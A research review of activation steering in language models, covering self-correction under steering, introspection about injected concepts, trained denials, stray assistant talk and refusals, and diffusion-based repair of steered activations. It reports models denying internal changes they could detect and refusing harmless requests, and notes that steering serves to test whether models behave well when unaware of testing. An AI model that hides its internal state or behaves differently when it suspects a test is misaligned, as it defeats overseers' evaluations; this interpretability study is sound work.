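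## Self-correction, denial and stray assistant talk under steering

Steered models sometimes correct themselves mid-answer. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct sometimes wanders off topic, writes something like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and starts again, even though the steering vector is still pushing it off topic. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens and why.

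Other steered models deny that anything unusual is going on, refuse a harmless request, or break off a story to offer the reader help. These replies are often fluent, and many resemble responses learned in chat training, so they could come from that training, from the odd text the model has just written, or from the vector itself.

### Starting an answer again

McKenzie and colleagues asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. At every generated token, they added the direction of one SAE feature unrelated to the question. They preferred features with concrete labels, because drifting into Hawaiian tourism is a more obvious mistake than drifting into diplomatic language.

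In one example, the model was asked how to calculate probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, which scored 0 out of 100. It then said it had made a mistake and explained probability well enough to score 75. The second attempt included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, from optics, so the steering was still affecting the text.

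Claude 4.5 Haiku split each answer into attempts wherever it found an explicit restart, and scored each attempt. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8 per cent of all answers its last attempt was better than its first. The other models (Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Gemma 2) improved in this way in less than 1 per cent of answers. None of the 7,892 answers produced without steering contained a restart.

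These figures leave out cases where a model returns to the question without announcing it. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for gradual recoveries, but it was unreliable. Answers it scored 8 or more out of 10 averaged 3.3 from a human rater, and it sometimes counted an answer written entirely in another language as a recovery. We therefore don't know how common silent recovery is.

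### Strong enough to derail, weak enough to recover

Some features derail an answer at much lower strengths than others, so McKenzie and colleagues searched for the strength at which each feature's first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. Most answers were either largely on topic or completely derailed. If on-topic answers score 90 and derailed ones score 5, for example, an average of 30 means about 70 per cent of answers have derailed.

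They also tried ten strengths, from well below this threshold to well above it. Restarts were most common slightly below the threshold, and at high strengths the answers became repetitive. Weak steering seldom makes an answer go wrong, so the model has little to correct, while strong steering leaves it unable to write a sensible correction.

Suppose weak steering derails 10 per cent of answers and the model restarts 10 per cent of those. Medium steering derails 70 per cent and the model restarts 8 per cent of those, while strong steering derails every answer and the model restarts 0.5 per cent. Restarts then occur in 1, 5.6 and 0.5 per cent of all answers, so they are most common under medium steering.

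The exact position of the peak is uncertain because there were only about 226 answers at each strength. The highest restart rate, 2.7 per cent, represents about six answers, and the highest rate of successful restarts, 1 per cent, about two. The rates were lower than in the main experiment because the sweep used the same strength for every feature, which was too strong for some and too weak for others.

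### What 26 features contribute

To look for parts of the model involved in restarting, McKenzie and colleagues paired each of its normal answers with either the original question or a different one. They found 26 SAE features whose activation differed between the matched and mismatched pairs. On average, 18 were more active when the answer didn't fit the question, and 8 were less active. Their labels include hesitation, document formatting and the end of a complete thought, so they can't all be described as "off-topic detectors".

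Setting all 26 features to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent and successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. First attempts were about as bad as before, so the drop wasn't due to the model having fewer mistakes to correct. Zeroing 26 random features with similar activity didn't reduce restarts. The chosen features evidently contribute to restarting, but the model still restarted about three-quarters as often without them.

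A check on 20 new questions gave weaker evidence. The model restarted successfully in 12 of 239 answers with the features intact and in 9 of 238 with all 26 set to zero. Zeroing only the group of eighteen gave 8 successes, and zeroing only the group of eight gave 7. Zeroing all 26 appeared to have less effect than zeroing either group alone, but with so few successes this is probably chance.

The features were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages that ended in a restart as in answers that needed no correction. Their activity began to change before the correction appeared. The off-topic text itself could have activated them, so this doesn't show that they detect the steering vector.

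### Reading the text is enough

To separate the effect of the vector from the effect of the text, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model only the question and the opening of a steered, off-topic answer, presented as the beginning of the copy's own answer.

| How the model wrote the answer | Answers with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, after 500 characters of off-topic text | 7.0% | About 95% |
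| Unsteered, after 1,100 characters | 13.5% | About 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,500 characters | 11.3% | About 95% |
| Unsteered, after 2,000 characters | 11.9% | About 95% |
| Steered throughout | 2 to 3% | About 50% |

The model can therefore restart its answer without any ability to detect steering. After a question about folding sheets and several sentences about something else, a correction is a plausible continuation. Restarts can be fairly common even if one is unlikely at any given point. If the chance is 0.7 per cent at the end of each sentence, about one answer in ten will contain a restart within 15 sentences.

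Steering interferes with self-correction. It raises the scores of words about the steered topic, which makes "wait" less likely. When the model restarts anyway, the vector is still active and can derail the next attempt. Multiplying the two columns gives the rate of improved answers, which is roughly 7 to 13 per cent for unsteered continuations but only 1 to 1.5 per cent for steered answers.

The table probably exaggerates the difference in how often the model restarts, because the experiment required long off-topic passages and so excluded questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early. In the main experiment, the steered model restarted 7.4 per cent of the time, which is within the unsteered range. The difference in how often restarts succeed is more convincing, because about half of the restarts in the main experiment also failed.

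A steered model can stay on topic after a successful restart, and having on-topic text to continue seems to explain only part of this. McKenzie and colleagues scored the text after the correction in 447 successful cases. It averaged 54.5, compared with 8.7 for steered text with nothing on topic before it. When they gave the steered model a clean on-topic passage of the same length to continue, the continuation averaged 30.4, so on-topic text accounts for a little under half of the improvement.

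They suggest that the model's own correction may be more helpful context than an ordinary passage, or that restarting engages some internal mechanism that resists the vector. A simpler possibility is that the comparison favours the corrections, because the 447 cases were all successes, whereas the continuations of the clean passage included failures. About half of all restarts fail. If those failures scored around 8.7, the average for all restarts would be about 32, almost the same as for the clean passage.

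A fairer test would stop each answer just after "Wait, I made a mistake!", let the steered model continue it many times, and score every continuation. If the scores still averaged well above 30, that high average would still need an explanation.

Getting a model to restart is easier than getting it to recover. When prompted to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, Llama 3.3 70B raised its restart rate from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent, but still only about half of the restarts helped. Training Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but the restarts were no more likely to succeed. In both cases, the steering vector was still acting on every word after the restart.

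### Asking Claude about an injected concept

A restart shows that a model can react to its own text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can report a steering vector before its effect shows in their text. He told Anthropic's commercial model Claude Opus 4.1 that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one.

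Lindsey made a vector for a word such as "dust" by recording the model's activation on "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average activation for other words. He added the vector from just before the question until the end of the reply. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model.

| Strength | Common reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Denies any injected thought | Says its processing feels normal |
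| Intermediate, best at 2 and 4 | Sometimes reports a thought and names it correctly | For "constellations", mentions Orion and the Big Dipper |
| High | Becomes absorbed in the concept | For "vegetables", "fruits and vegetables are good for me" |
| Very high | Garbled text | |

The ranges overlap because the right strength depends on the concept. Even at the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in only about 20 per cent of trials, while it reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without a vector. A reply counted as a success only if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. The model couldn't have passed by noticing that it had started writing about constellations, so its own text can't explain these reports the way it explains Llama's restarts.

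Some other replies did look like Llama's restarts. With a vector for "amphitheaters" at a later layer, the model first denied detecting anything, then wrote that its mental state "feels like my typical amphitheaters". It then wrote "wait, that's odd" and changed its answer to yes. A denial can therefore appear in the same reply as an obvious effect of the vector. This also happened when the injected concept was "ocean". The model denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

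One objection is that steering may make the model more likely to answer yes to any question, including the one about injected thoughts. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and the vectors didn't make it answer yes more often. But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an earlier test of another model, Mistral 22B, in which steering shifted answers towards "yes" about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injection.

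Random vectors also led to far fewer reports. Opus 4.1 reported nothing until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. The vector's length alone therefore doesn't explain the reports. Lindsey suggests that some mechanism may react when an activation differs from what is expected in that context, perhaps only along certain directions.

### Denial as a trained habit

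*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* looked for such a mechanism in Gemma 3 27B and found "gate" features that favour the answer "No" and are active without steering. An injected vector activates many other features, which suppress the gates and allow the model to say yes. Resetting the 200 most important gates to their unsteered values reduced the share of injections that the model reported from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

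This habit of saying no seems to come from post-training. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not one had been injected. The chat version made no false claims but missed most injections. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised correct detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false claims from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Chat training had apparently taught the model to deny having thoughts even when it could tell that something was different.

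In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during only an earlier part of a conversation, then asked it about the injection. The model almost always denied it, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in the inner layers, which weakened in the last few layers. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with hardly any increase in false claims. A denial is therefore poor evidence that steering left the model's internal state undisturbed.

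*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also found that as steering got stronger, Gemma's attention moved from the first token of the text to the positions with the injected vector. Many models attend heavily to the first token when there is nothing in particular to retrieve. The shift probably copies more of the concept into later tokens, on top of what the vector adds to them directly, and might help explain why a model fixates on it.

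But attention shifted just as much for concepts the model failed to report as for those it reported, so the shift can't determine whether the model gives a correct report or a denial. Removing whole attention layers also had little effect on detection, while changing certain feed-forward layers had a large effect.

### A sea story interrupted by an assistant

The best examples of stray assistant talk come from an art project described in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026). Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an endless story in the style of Joseph Conrad's *Typhoon*, a novella about a steamer caught in a storm. The model started from Conrad's first paragraph, then kept extending its own text about 150 tokens at a time. Its instructions were to write only story prose and never to address the reader.

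Cayley, the project's literary artist, rated all 529 paragraphs of the novella from calm to hurricane. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations on the calmest and stormiest passages. Adding the vector made the story calmer, and subtracting it made it stormier. The researchers tested relative strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 and kept eight settings that produced reasonably coherent text in short trials.

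One study compared four ways of writing a story that followed a novella's changes in weather. An AI judge then flagged passages that were incoherent, had left the world of the story, or sounded like an AI assistant.

| Method | Passages flagged |
|---|---|
| No steering | 50% |
| A prompt describing the intended weather | 44% |
| Steering with the setting closest to the intended weather | 65% |
| Steering with several settings and keeping the best-fitting passage | 58% |

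Half of the unsteered passages were also flawed, so much of the trouble comes from having a small model write at length from its own earlier text. Stories drifted from their setting under all four methods, but assistant talk appeared almost only with steering. In one passage, the model refused to create content promoting suicide and gave the number of a crisis line. Another passage began, "Thank goodness the issue with the server has subsided!" In a third, the model apologised for "the inconsistencies in my previous responses" before returning to the captain on his deck.

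The judge was also instructed to count a story that slipped into first-person narration as assistant behaviour, so some flagged passages may have been a sailor speaking rather than an assistant. This could inflate the rate, although the quoted refusals and apologies clearly came from the assistant.

The text the model had already written strongly affected what it wrote next. The judge considered 82 per cent of continuations clean after ten clean passages, but only 28 per cent after ten flawed ones. Wei and colleagues got better stories by checking candidate passages for damage and rejecting the bad ones. With the longest context they tested, this cut the number of flawed passages to between a third and a half of what it had been. Constantly steering away from flawed text with a second vector made no clear difference, so keeping bad text out of the context seems to have worked better than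 counteracting its effects.

### Why a steered model might refuse

There is little direct evidence on refusals as a form of breakdown. Most studies of over-steering measure repetition, perplexity or general quality, and don't count refusals separately. The art project did count assistant talk, but it used one small model and one story. We don't yet know how often ordinary over-steering causes refusals, or whether refusals become more common as steering strength increases.

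One explanation is that the model returns to a trained default. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct learned to act as an assistant, and to write a sea story it must follow an instruction to behave differently. If steering weakens the effect of that instruction, the model may revert to assistant talk, much as a model can revert to English when it loses the signal for another language. This would explain why a model offers help in the middle of a storm scene, and why very different steering vectors might produce the same kind of talk.

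In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, however, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) disturbed Gemma 2 9B Instruct with random features and asked it 50 harmless questions three times each. The model never refused. If it refused whenever something was wrong with its activations, there should have been at least a few refusals. But they used a moderate strength, so a stronger disturbance might have a different effect.

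The garbled text itself may also be enough to produce assistant talk. After several garbled paragraphs, a chat model may be more likely to apologise and try again than to continue the story as if nothing had happened. The apology for inconsistencies fits this explanation particularly well, since the story probably did contain some. Llama's restarts show that a model can react to a bad answer without a steering vector.

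The unsteered stories are a partial test. They were also full of flawed passages but contained almost no assistant talk, so flawed text alone isn't enough to produce it. But their flaws may have been the wrong kind, because a story whose setting shifts to a hospital is still fluent prose. Incoherent text was most common with the simpler form of steering. Someone could settle this by giving the garbled passages to the unsteered model, as McKenzie and colleagues did with off-topic answers, and counting how often assistant talk appears.

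A third possibility is that the vector itself causes the refusal. Khindkar and Povarova also clamped 250 features associated with harmful requests at their average values on those requests. Gemma then refused 8 of the 50 harmless questions. Asked how to learn Spanish, it warned that learning a language was "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Clamping features associated with questions about the model itself led to 7 refusals or deflections, but for a different reason. The model said that as a language model it couldn't personally learn anything.

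The wording of a refusal can therefore hint at its cause. In another experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added a direction for harmful content while Gemma was declining to reveal its instructions. Gemma still declined, but its use of words about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same length didn't have this effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusals of harmless requests increased steadily as steering along refusal directions got stronger. These refusals are the vector's intended effect on the wrong questions, so they can occur without the model breaking down.

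A vector for stormy prose could have a similar effect by accident. The stormiest passages in *Typhoon* are about violence and men in danger, so the vector may overlap with the direction for harmful content. That would explain the refusals about suicide and injury, but not the apologies. The prompted stories make it less likely that the model refused simply because the story was violent. Those stories contained almost no assistant talk, even though their prompts also asked for violent language at the height of the storm.

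A single passage may have several causes. "Thank goodness the issue with the server has subsided!" sounds like a support assistant, but "subsided" would fit a steering vector for calm seas. The mood may come from the vector, while the assistant's voice may come from chat training.

A simple first test would be to measure the overlap between the storm vector and Llama's refusal direction. A better test would be to remove the overlap, restore the vector to its original length and generate the stories again. If the refusals disappeared but the apologies remained, the two would need different explanations. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show whether any disturbance is enough to make the model return to assistant talk.

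### Will the usable range of strengths shrink?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that steering will become less useful as models improve. A model recovers from steering that is too weak and becomes incoherent under steering that is too strong, so steering only works at strengths in between. The post argues that better models will recover from stronger steering, so this range could shrink to nothing. This would be a problem for researchers who use steering to test whether models behave well when they don't suspect they are being tested.

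The post's own evidence comes from steering Gemma 3 models to call a caracara an owl, where the larger models became incoherent first. It adds two questions, one with a vector for Sydney instead of Canberra and the other with a vector for Venus instead of Mercury. Across the three smaller models, the usable range again narrowed as model size increased. But the upper limit of that range was based on only five simple Python exercises, so the score could change only in steps of 20 percentage points.

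The author also suspects that a large model may store the same fact in many layers, which would raise the lower limit even if the model could not notice steering. A commenter who used another steering method on Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters found no clear limit.

Studies conflict on whether larger models are harder to steer. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that a steering vector's maximum effect shrank as the model got bigger, and suggests that the extra computation drowns out the vector. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the opposite in Pythia, a family of open research models. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 at 6.9 billion, and the average effect more than tripled. Both the number of concepts and the average effect levelled off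 between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

Larger models also seem to stay coherent under stronger steering. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found higher safe strengths in Qwen3 32B than in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, although the smaller models had received a different kind of fine-tuning. The larger Llama in Hao and colleagues' tests also tolerated more steering. If both limits rise with size, the usable range moves to higher strengths but needn't get narrower. For example, a range from 0.3 to 0.6 of the activation's length could become 0.5 to 1.0, which is wider in absolute terms and has the same ratio between its ends. Testing the forecast requires measuring both limits, and most of these studies measured only one.

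The usable range varies a great deal even among models of similar size. *How Far Can You Steer?* tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours. For each setting, it checked on new data whether the behaviour still changed and whether scores on three general tests stayed within a chosen limit. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5 per cent of settings passed, compared with 72.7 per cent with a limit of 3. Allowing 5 points added little. This variation could easily hide a trend with model size if a study used only a few vectors or chose a different limit for acceptable damage.

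Self-correction has so far been too rare to have much effect on the lower limit. At steering strengths chosen to derail most answers, Llama 3.3 70B improved its answer by restarting in fewer than 4 of 100 cases. An explicit instruction to stay on topic raised this to about 15 in 100, a rate that would start to affect the limit.

It is also uncertain whether the 70-billion-parameter model restarted more often because of its size. McKenzie and colleagues steered it 41 per cent of the way through its layers but steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama at 59 per cent, so the larger model had a greater share of its layers left in which to counteract the vector. They chose the larger model's layer partly because it gave clearer examples of recovery. Steering both models at the same relative depth would be a fairer comparison, and repeating it with much stronger models would come closer to testing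 the forecast.

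## Moving steered activations back towards normal ones

Luo and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests of the off-distribution hypothesis. They steered Llama 8B, used a second network to move each steered activation back towards ordinary ones, and let the model continue from there. At the same level of fluency, the model's output showed more of the steered concept with this adjustment than without it. This supports the idea that abnormal activations cause some of the damage, but how strongly depends on what "off-distribution" means and on whether the adjustment did more than weaken the steering.

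The term can mean that no prompt could produce the steered activation, that the activation lies far from ordinary ones, or that the later layers process it incorrectly. Any one of these can be true without the others. Golden Gate Claude's bridge feature was far above its natural maximum, but the later layers still used it to produce accurate details about the bridge. An unsteered model can also get stuck repeating itself, even though all its activations come from ordinary processing of text.

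### What no prompt can produce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves the claim about prompts under a few conditions. The functions inside the network must be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them exactly near every point. GELU, a smooth function common in language models, meets this condition, but ReLU doesn't because it has a sharp corner. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must take a finite number of steps. The theorem concerns exact equality, so an activation that differs from an ordinary one only in the tenth decimal place counts as unreachable.

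The proof uses the squared distance between the steered activation for one prompt and the ordinary activation for another. This distance is a real-analytic function of the weights and the steering vector, so either it is zero everywhere or random weights and a random vector make it zero with probability zero. A single case with a non-zero distance rules out the first possibility. Since all possible prompts can be listed one by one, these zero probabilities add up to zero, and the steered activation therefore has zero probability of matching the ordinary activation for any prompt.

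Steering vectors aren't random in practice, so the paper also covers differences of means, provided each average uses at least two texts. Someone could still force a match by steering with the difference between two prompts' activations, but the match would almost surely end at the next token.

The researchers also tried to recover prompts from activations in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary until one reproduces the activation at the first position, then keeps that token and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. But when they picked the token whose activation was closest at each position, instead of requiring an exact match, they usually recovered the original prompt, even under strong steering.

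This doesn't mean that the steering was gentle. If v has length one and h′ is the ordinary activation for some candidate token, then

‖h + αv − h′‖² = ‖h − h′‖² + 2α v·(h − h′) + α²

When v is nearly perpendicular to the differences between tokens, the middle term is small, so steering adds about α² to every squared distance. The original token therefore stays the closest, no matter how far the activation has moved from all of them.

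The theorem also holds for weak steering, so it can't explain why text breaks down under strong steering. The breakdown probably depends on how close a steered activation comes to one that a prompt produces, which the paper leaves for future work. The theorem doesn't cover rounding on real computers, although the experiments gave the same result in a model with heavily rounded weights.

### Turning an activation and stretching it

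An activation can be far from normal in its angle or in its length. Aparin and Gaintseva found that making turned activations 20 per cent longer lowered perplexity at a cosine of 0.7, and they also tested smaller angles. The table gives averages over their seven models. The perplexity ratio compares the steered and unsteered models on a fixed set of Wikipedia passages, and the gain is the change in the target behaviour in percentage points.

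| Cosine with steering direction | Perplexity ratio, original length | Perplexity ratio, 20% longer | Gain, original length | Gain, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

The angle causes most of the damage. Raising the cosine from 0.5 to 0.7 made the perplexity ratio 19 times as large and roughly halved the gain at the original length. The extra length had a clear benefit only at these two larger angles.

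It helped even though it made the activation's length less normal. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, activation lengths for generated tokens at the steered layer have a standard deviation of about 12.5 per cent of the average, so an extra 20 per cent is 1.6 standard deviations. An unusual length is therefore not harmful in itself, at least for deviations of this size.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama was more sensitive to large angles than the average model. At a cosine of 0.7, its perplexity ratio was 453, or 282 with the extra length. This conflicts with the other evidence that larger models tolerate stronger steering, although those studies set the strength in different ways.

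The damage also depends on how the turning is distributed across tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva compared turning every token's activation by the same angle with adding a fixed vector, restoring the original lengths both times and matching the average cosine. At high strengths, turning every token by the same angle raised perplexity much more. One possible reason is that the first token, which many models attend to heavily, has an unusually long activation in Llama and Qwen models. Adding a fixed vector therefore hardly turns it, while the same-angle method turns it as much as any other token. Leaving the first token unsteered would test this explanation.

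Another of their experiments complicates the idea that damage depends on how far activations are from normal ones. They kept the activation's length and its cosine with the steering direction fixed, and rotated the rest of it by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by 22 to 23 per cent on average, but by 32 to 43 per cent when they rotated towards directions in which activations naturally vary most, compared with 15 to 21 per cent for random directions.

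If the harm came from activations being abnormal, moving them along the directions of greatest natural variation should do the least harm. Perhaps these directions carry much of the text's content, so the later layers work correctly but process the altered activation as if the text were about something else. That could also make the model predict the passage badly. But each of these two averages comes from only two combinations of model and dataset.

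The path steering takes may also matter. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studied questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. When the researchers fitted a curved surface to the model's activations and steered along it, the model's answers moved smoothly from one day to the next. Steering in a straight line took the answers through unnatural combinations. If the activations for the seven days form a ring, for example, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of the ring, where no day's activations lie.

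### A decline assumed and then fitted

*Why Steering Works* proposes a formula for how distance could turn into misreading. It gives every activation a validity between 0 and 1 for how reliably the later layers can decode it. Validity is highest near the region of ordinary activations, and on average it falls as steering gets stronger. For positive strengths, the paper uses

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₊)² / L)^(−p)

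Here α₊ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the region, L sets how far steering can go before validity drops much, and p sets how steep the drop is. Negative strengths have their own three constants.

If α₊ is 0, L is 4 and p is 1, validity is 0.8 at a strength of 1, 0.5 at a strength of 2 and 0.2 at a strength of 4. The model's preference for the target concept depends on strength multiplied by validity. With a slope of 1 and no starting preference, the preference is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8 at these strengths, so it rises and then falls, as Louapre's concept score did. Utility, the model's ability to give any sensible answer, depends only on validity, so it keeps falling as strength increases.

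The researchers measured preference and utility in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B using pairs of prewritten answers, one showing the concept and the other its opposite. Preference is the log-odds of one answer against the other, and utility comes from their combined probability. Averaged over three datasets, the fitted curves accounted for 94 to 99 per cent of the variation in preference and 98 to 99 per cent in utility.

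This close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper assumes that validity declines with distance, and its fit uses steering strength instead of measured distance. The utility curve also has eight adjustable constants, enough to fit many smooth, hump-shaped curves. Steering also worsens predictions in the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed, which has no layers that could process steered activations incorrectly. Measured utility also falls whenever a model assigns more probability to a good answer that differs from the two prewritten ones.

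### Adding noise and removing it

Luo and colleagues trained a network to learn the shape of the normal region instead of assuming one. The network is a diffusion model, a type best known from image generators. They trained it on one billion activations from layer 15 of Llama 8B, recorded while Llama processed web pages. The diffusion model has 3.4 billion parameters, nearly half as many as Llama.

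In training, they mixed an ordinary activation z₀ with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε

The mixture is all activation at t = 0 and all noise at t = 1. The network receives the mixture and the value of t, and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. Starting from noise and moving in small steps opposite to the predicted direction produces something that resembles an ordinary activation.

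To adjust a steered activation, they used the same network in four steps:

1. Rescale each entry so that ordinary activations have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Mix the result half and half with fresh noise, which corresponds to t = 0.5.
3. Remove the noise in 20 small steps.
4. Undo the rescaling and let Llama continue with the new activation.

The noise hides fine detail in the steered activation, and the network fills in detail typical of ordinary activations. Starting from an equal mixture of noise and the steered activation preserves part of that activation, ideally including the concept.

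As a simplified case, suppose ordinary activations follow a bell curve in every direction, with a standard deviation of s along the direction of the steering push. A perfectly trained network would then keep, on average, a fraction √(s² / (s² + 1)) of the push.

| Natural standard deviation along the direction | Share of the push that survives |
|---|---|
| 3 | 95% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 10% |

The adjustment mostly preserves a push along directions in which ordinary activations vary widely and mostly removes a push along directions in which they hardly vary. Although real activations don't follow a simple bell curve, this selectivity lets the method test the off-distribution hypothesis. A steering vector may combine a concept that ordinary text expresses to varying degrees with components that ordinary text almost never produces. The adjustment should keep the concept and remove most of those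 abnormal components. If the text improves while the concept stays equally strong, the abnormal components were causing some of the damage.

The adjustment itself slightly worsens the model's predictions. When Luo and colleagues applied it to unsteered activations, the model's cross-entropy rose by 0.05, or about 5 per cent in perplexity. Reconstructing the activations with an SAE raised cross-entropy by 0.20, or about 22 per cent in perplexity. Because the adjustment adds random noise, probably no prompt would produce exactly the same activations. The model still works well with them, which again suggests that activations do little harm just because no prompt can produce them.

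### More of the concept at the same fluency

Luo and colleagues tested the adjustment in three steering experiments. In the first, they steered the base version of Llama 8B with 500 random SAE features. In the second, they steered the same model towards positive and negative sentiment with differences of means. In the third, they steered the Instruct version towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. They varied the steering strength in each experiment and plotted the concept score against fluency. In all three, the adjusted model reached higher concept scores at the same fluency.

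They also published example texts from pairs of settings with equal or similar fluency.

| Steering | Strength without adjustment | Strength with adjustment | Fluency without and with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 1.2 (relative) | 1.6 (relative) | 2.6 and 2.6 (lower is better) |
| SAE features | 0.8 (relative) | 0.87 (relative) | 0.56 and 0.65 out of 2 |
| Evil persona | α = 2.0 | α = 3.0 | 34 and 34 out of 100 |

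The adjustment allowed a stronger concept in the SAE and persona texts at the same quality, but their fluency scores were still low.

In some examples, the adjustment still made a striking difference. Steered towards positive sentiment, the unadjusted model continued "as a young child," by repeating "I was a very good student", while the adjusted model wrote about being fascinated by a story about a little girl. After another opening, which mentioned government plans, the unadjusted model produced a number made up almost entirely of zeros, while the adjusted model wrote an announcement of a railway line 1,000 kilometres long.

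The adjustment can make the output express the concept better without making it more useful. In another example, Luo and colleagues steered with a feature for proper nouns and significant dates and asked the model to solve a cubic equation. Without the adjustment, the model produced a long list of multiple-choice options. With it, the model invented a history of the equation, with dates from 1983 to 1995, which matched the feature better but didn't solve the equation.

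### Did the adjustment just weaken the steering?

In the bell-curve example, a push along a direction with a standard deviation of 1 keeps 71 per cent of its size, so a strength of 1.6 acts like 1.1 and a strength of 3 acts like 2.1. In the table, the unadjusted settings with the same fluency were 1.2 and 2.0, which is roughly what we would expect if the adjustment merely weakened the steering.

The concept scores are harder to explain this way. Reducing the strength by the same proportion everywhere only moves along the original trade-off between concept and fluency, so it can't improve both. Reducing it unevenly might. The adjustment probably pulls hardest on the most extreme activations, including those that were already close to the target before steering. CLABS, the method that steered Llama 3.1 8B away from toxic language, reduced repetition by often not steering tokens that were already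 close to the target, without moving any activation back towards normal.

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, improved results by adjusting only the steering strength. At each token, they chose the largest strength that kept the activation within the range containing 95 per cent of the activations for the target behaviour. They measured this range with the Mahalanobis distance, which scales displacement by the natural variation in each direction. A displacement of 2 counts as 1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 2, but as 20 along one with a standard deviation of 0.1.

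On three tasks with free-form answers, this method corrected an average of 64 per cent of the Llama 3.1 8B answers that had lacked the target behaviour, with a perplexity of 4.6. A fixed strength of 1.5 corrected 36 per cent, with a perplexity of 4.5. Setting the strength separately for each token can therefore improve the trade-off without repairing the activation.

This is fairly weak evidence that distance from normal matters. On a task about refusals, a fixed strength of 1 worked just as well in Gemma 2 2B (93 per cent against 92) and gave lower perplexity. The distance was also measured only along the main directions, which accounted for 40 per cent of the variation, so an activation could pass the check and still be far from normal in the other directions.

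Vogels and colleagues also report that a competing method made Gemma 2 2B keep repeating "Here" on the refusal task. They attribute this collapse to the method's higher average steering strength, α. But its average α was almost the same on all three tasks, at 0.27 or 0.28, while perplexity was 18.1 on the refusal task and at most 6.1 on the other two. The steering vectors came from different data and may have had different lengths, so equal values of α needn't mean equally strong steering.

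A transformer can also have a filter built in. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained models that rewrite the input to each feed-forward step as a few active features, so the step can respond only to what those features capture. Steering worked better in these models than in ordinary transformers with SAEs. The filter may have helped by removing abnormal parts of the activations, but the two kinds of model also had different features to steer with, which could also explain the result.

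Comparing diffusion models of different quality gives better evidence that the diffusion model does more than weaken steering. Luo and colleagues trained several on activations from the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Those trained with more compute learned the distribution of ordinary activations more accurately and gave better combined scores for concept and fluency at relative strengths of 1 and above. If the adjustment only weakened steering, the diffusion model's accuracy shouldn't matter much. However, part of the improvement could still come from better diffusion models doing less damage of their own.

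### Counting failures before and after

Some failures may also not show up in the fluency scores. In the sentiment examples, fluency was the negative log-likelihood under Llama itself, which is the logarithm of perplexity if averaged over tokens. Loops can lower this score, which makes the text count as more fluent. The repeated sentence about a good student came from a setting with the same average fluency as the adjusted one. A judge that reads the text would notice that loop, but might still rate a polite refusal or a good sentence in the wrong language as highly fluent.

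An average also doesn't show which failures became rarer. The same improvement could come from fewer loops, better grammar or fewer invented words. The effects of the safeguards in *A Coin Flip Per Token* are similarly hard to separate. The researchers restored each activation's length, limited its component along the steering vector and added a repetition penalty, but only tested all three together. We therefore can't tell which one helped, or whether it was one that changes the activations.

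The missing experiment would compare steering with and without the adjustment at equal concept strength, counting loops, language changes and refusals separately. Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature would be a good place to start because he steered at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the diffusion model covers that layer of Llama 8B and also works on the Instruct version. Emotion and persona vectors could be tested next, with many prompts for each.

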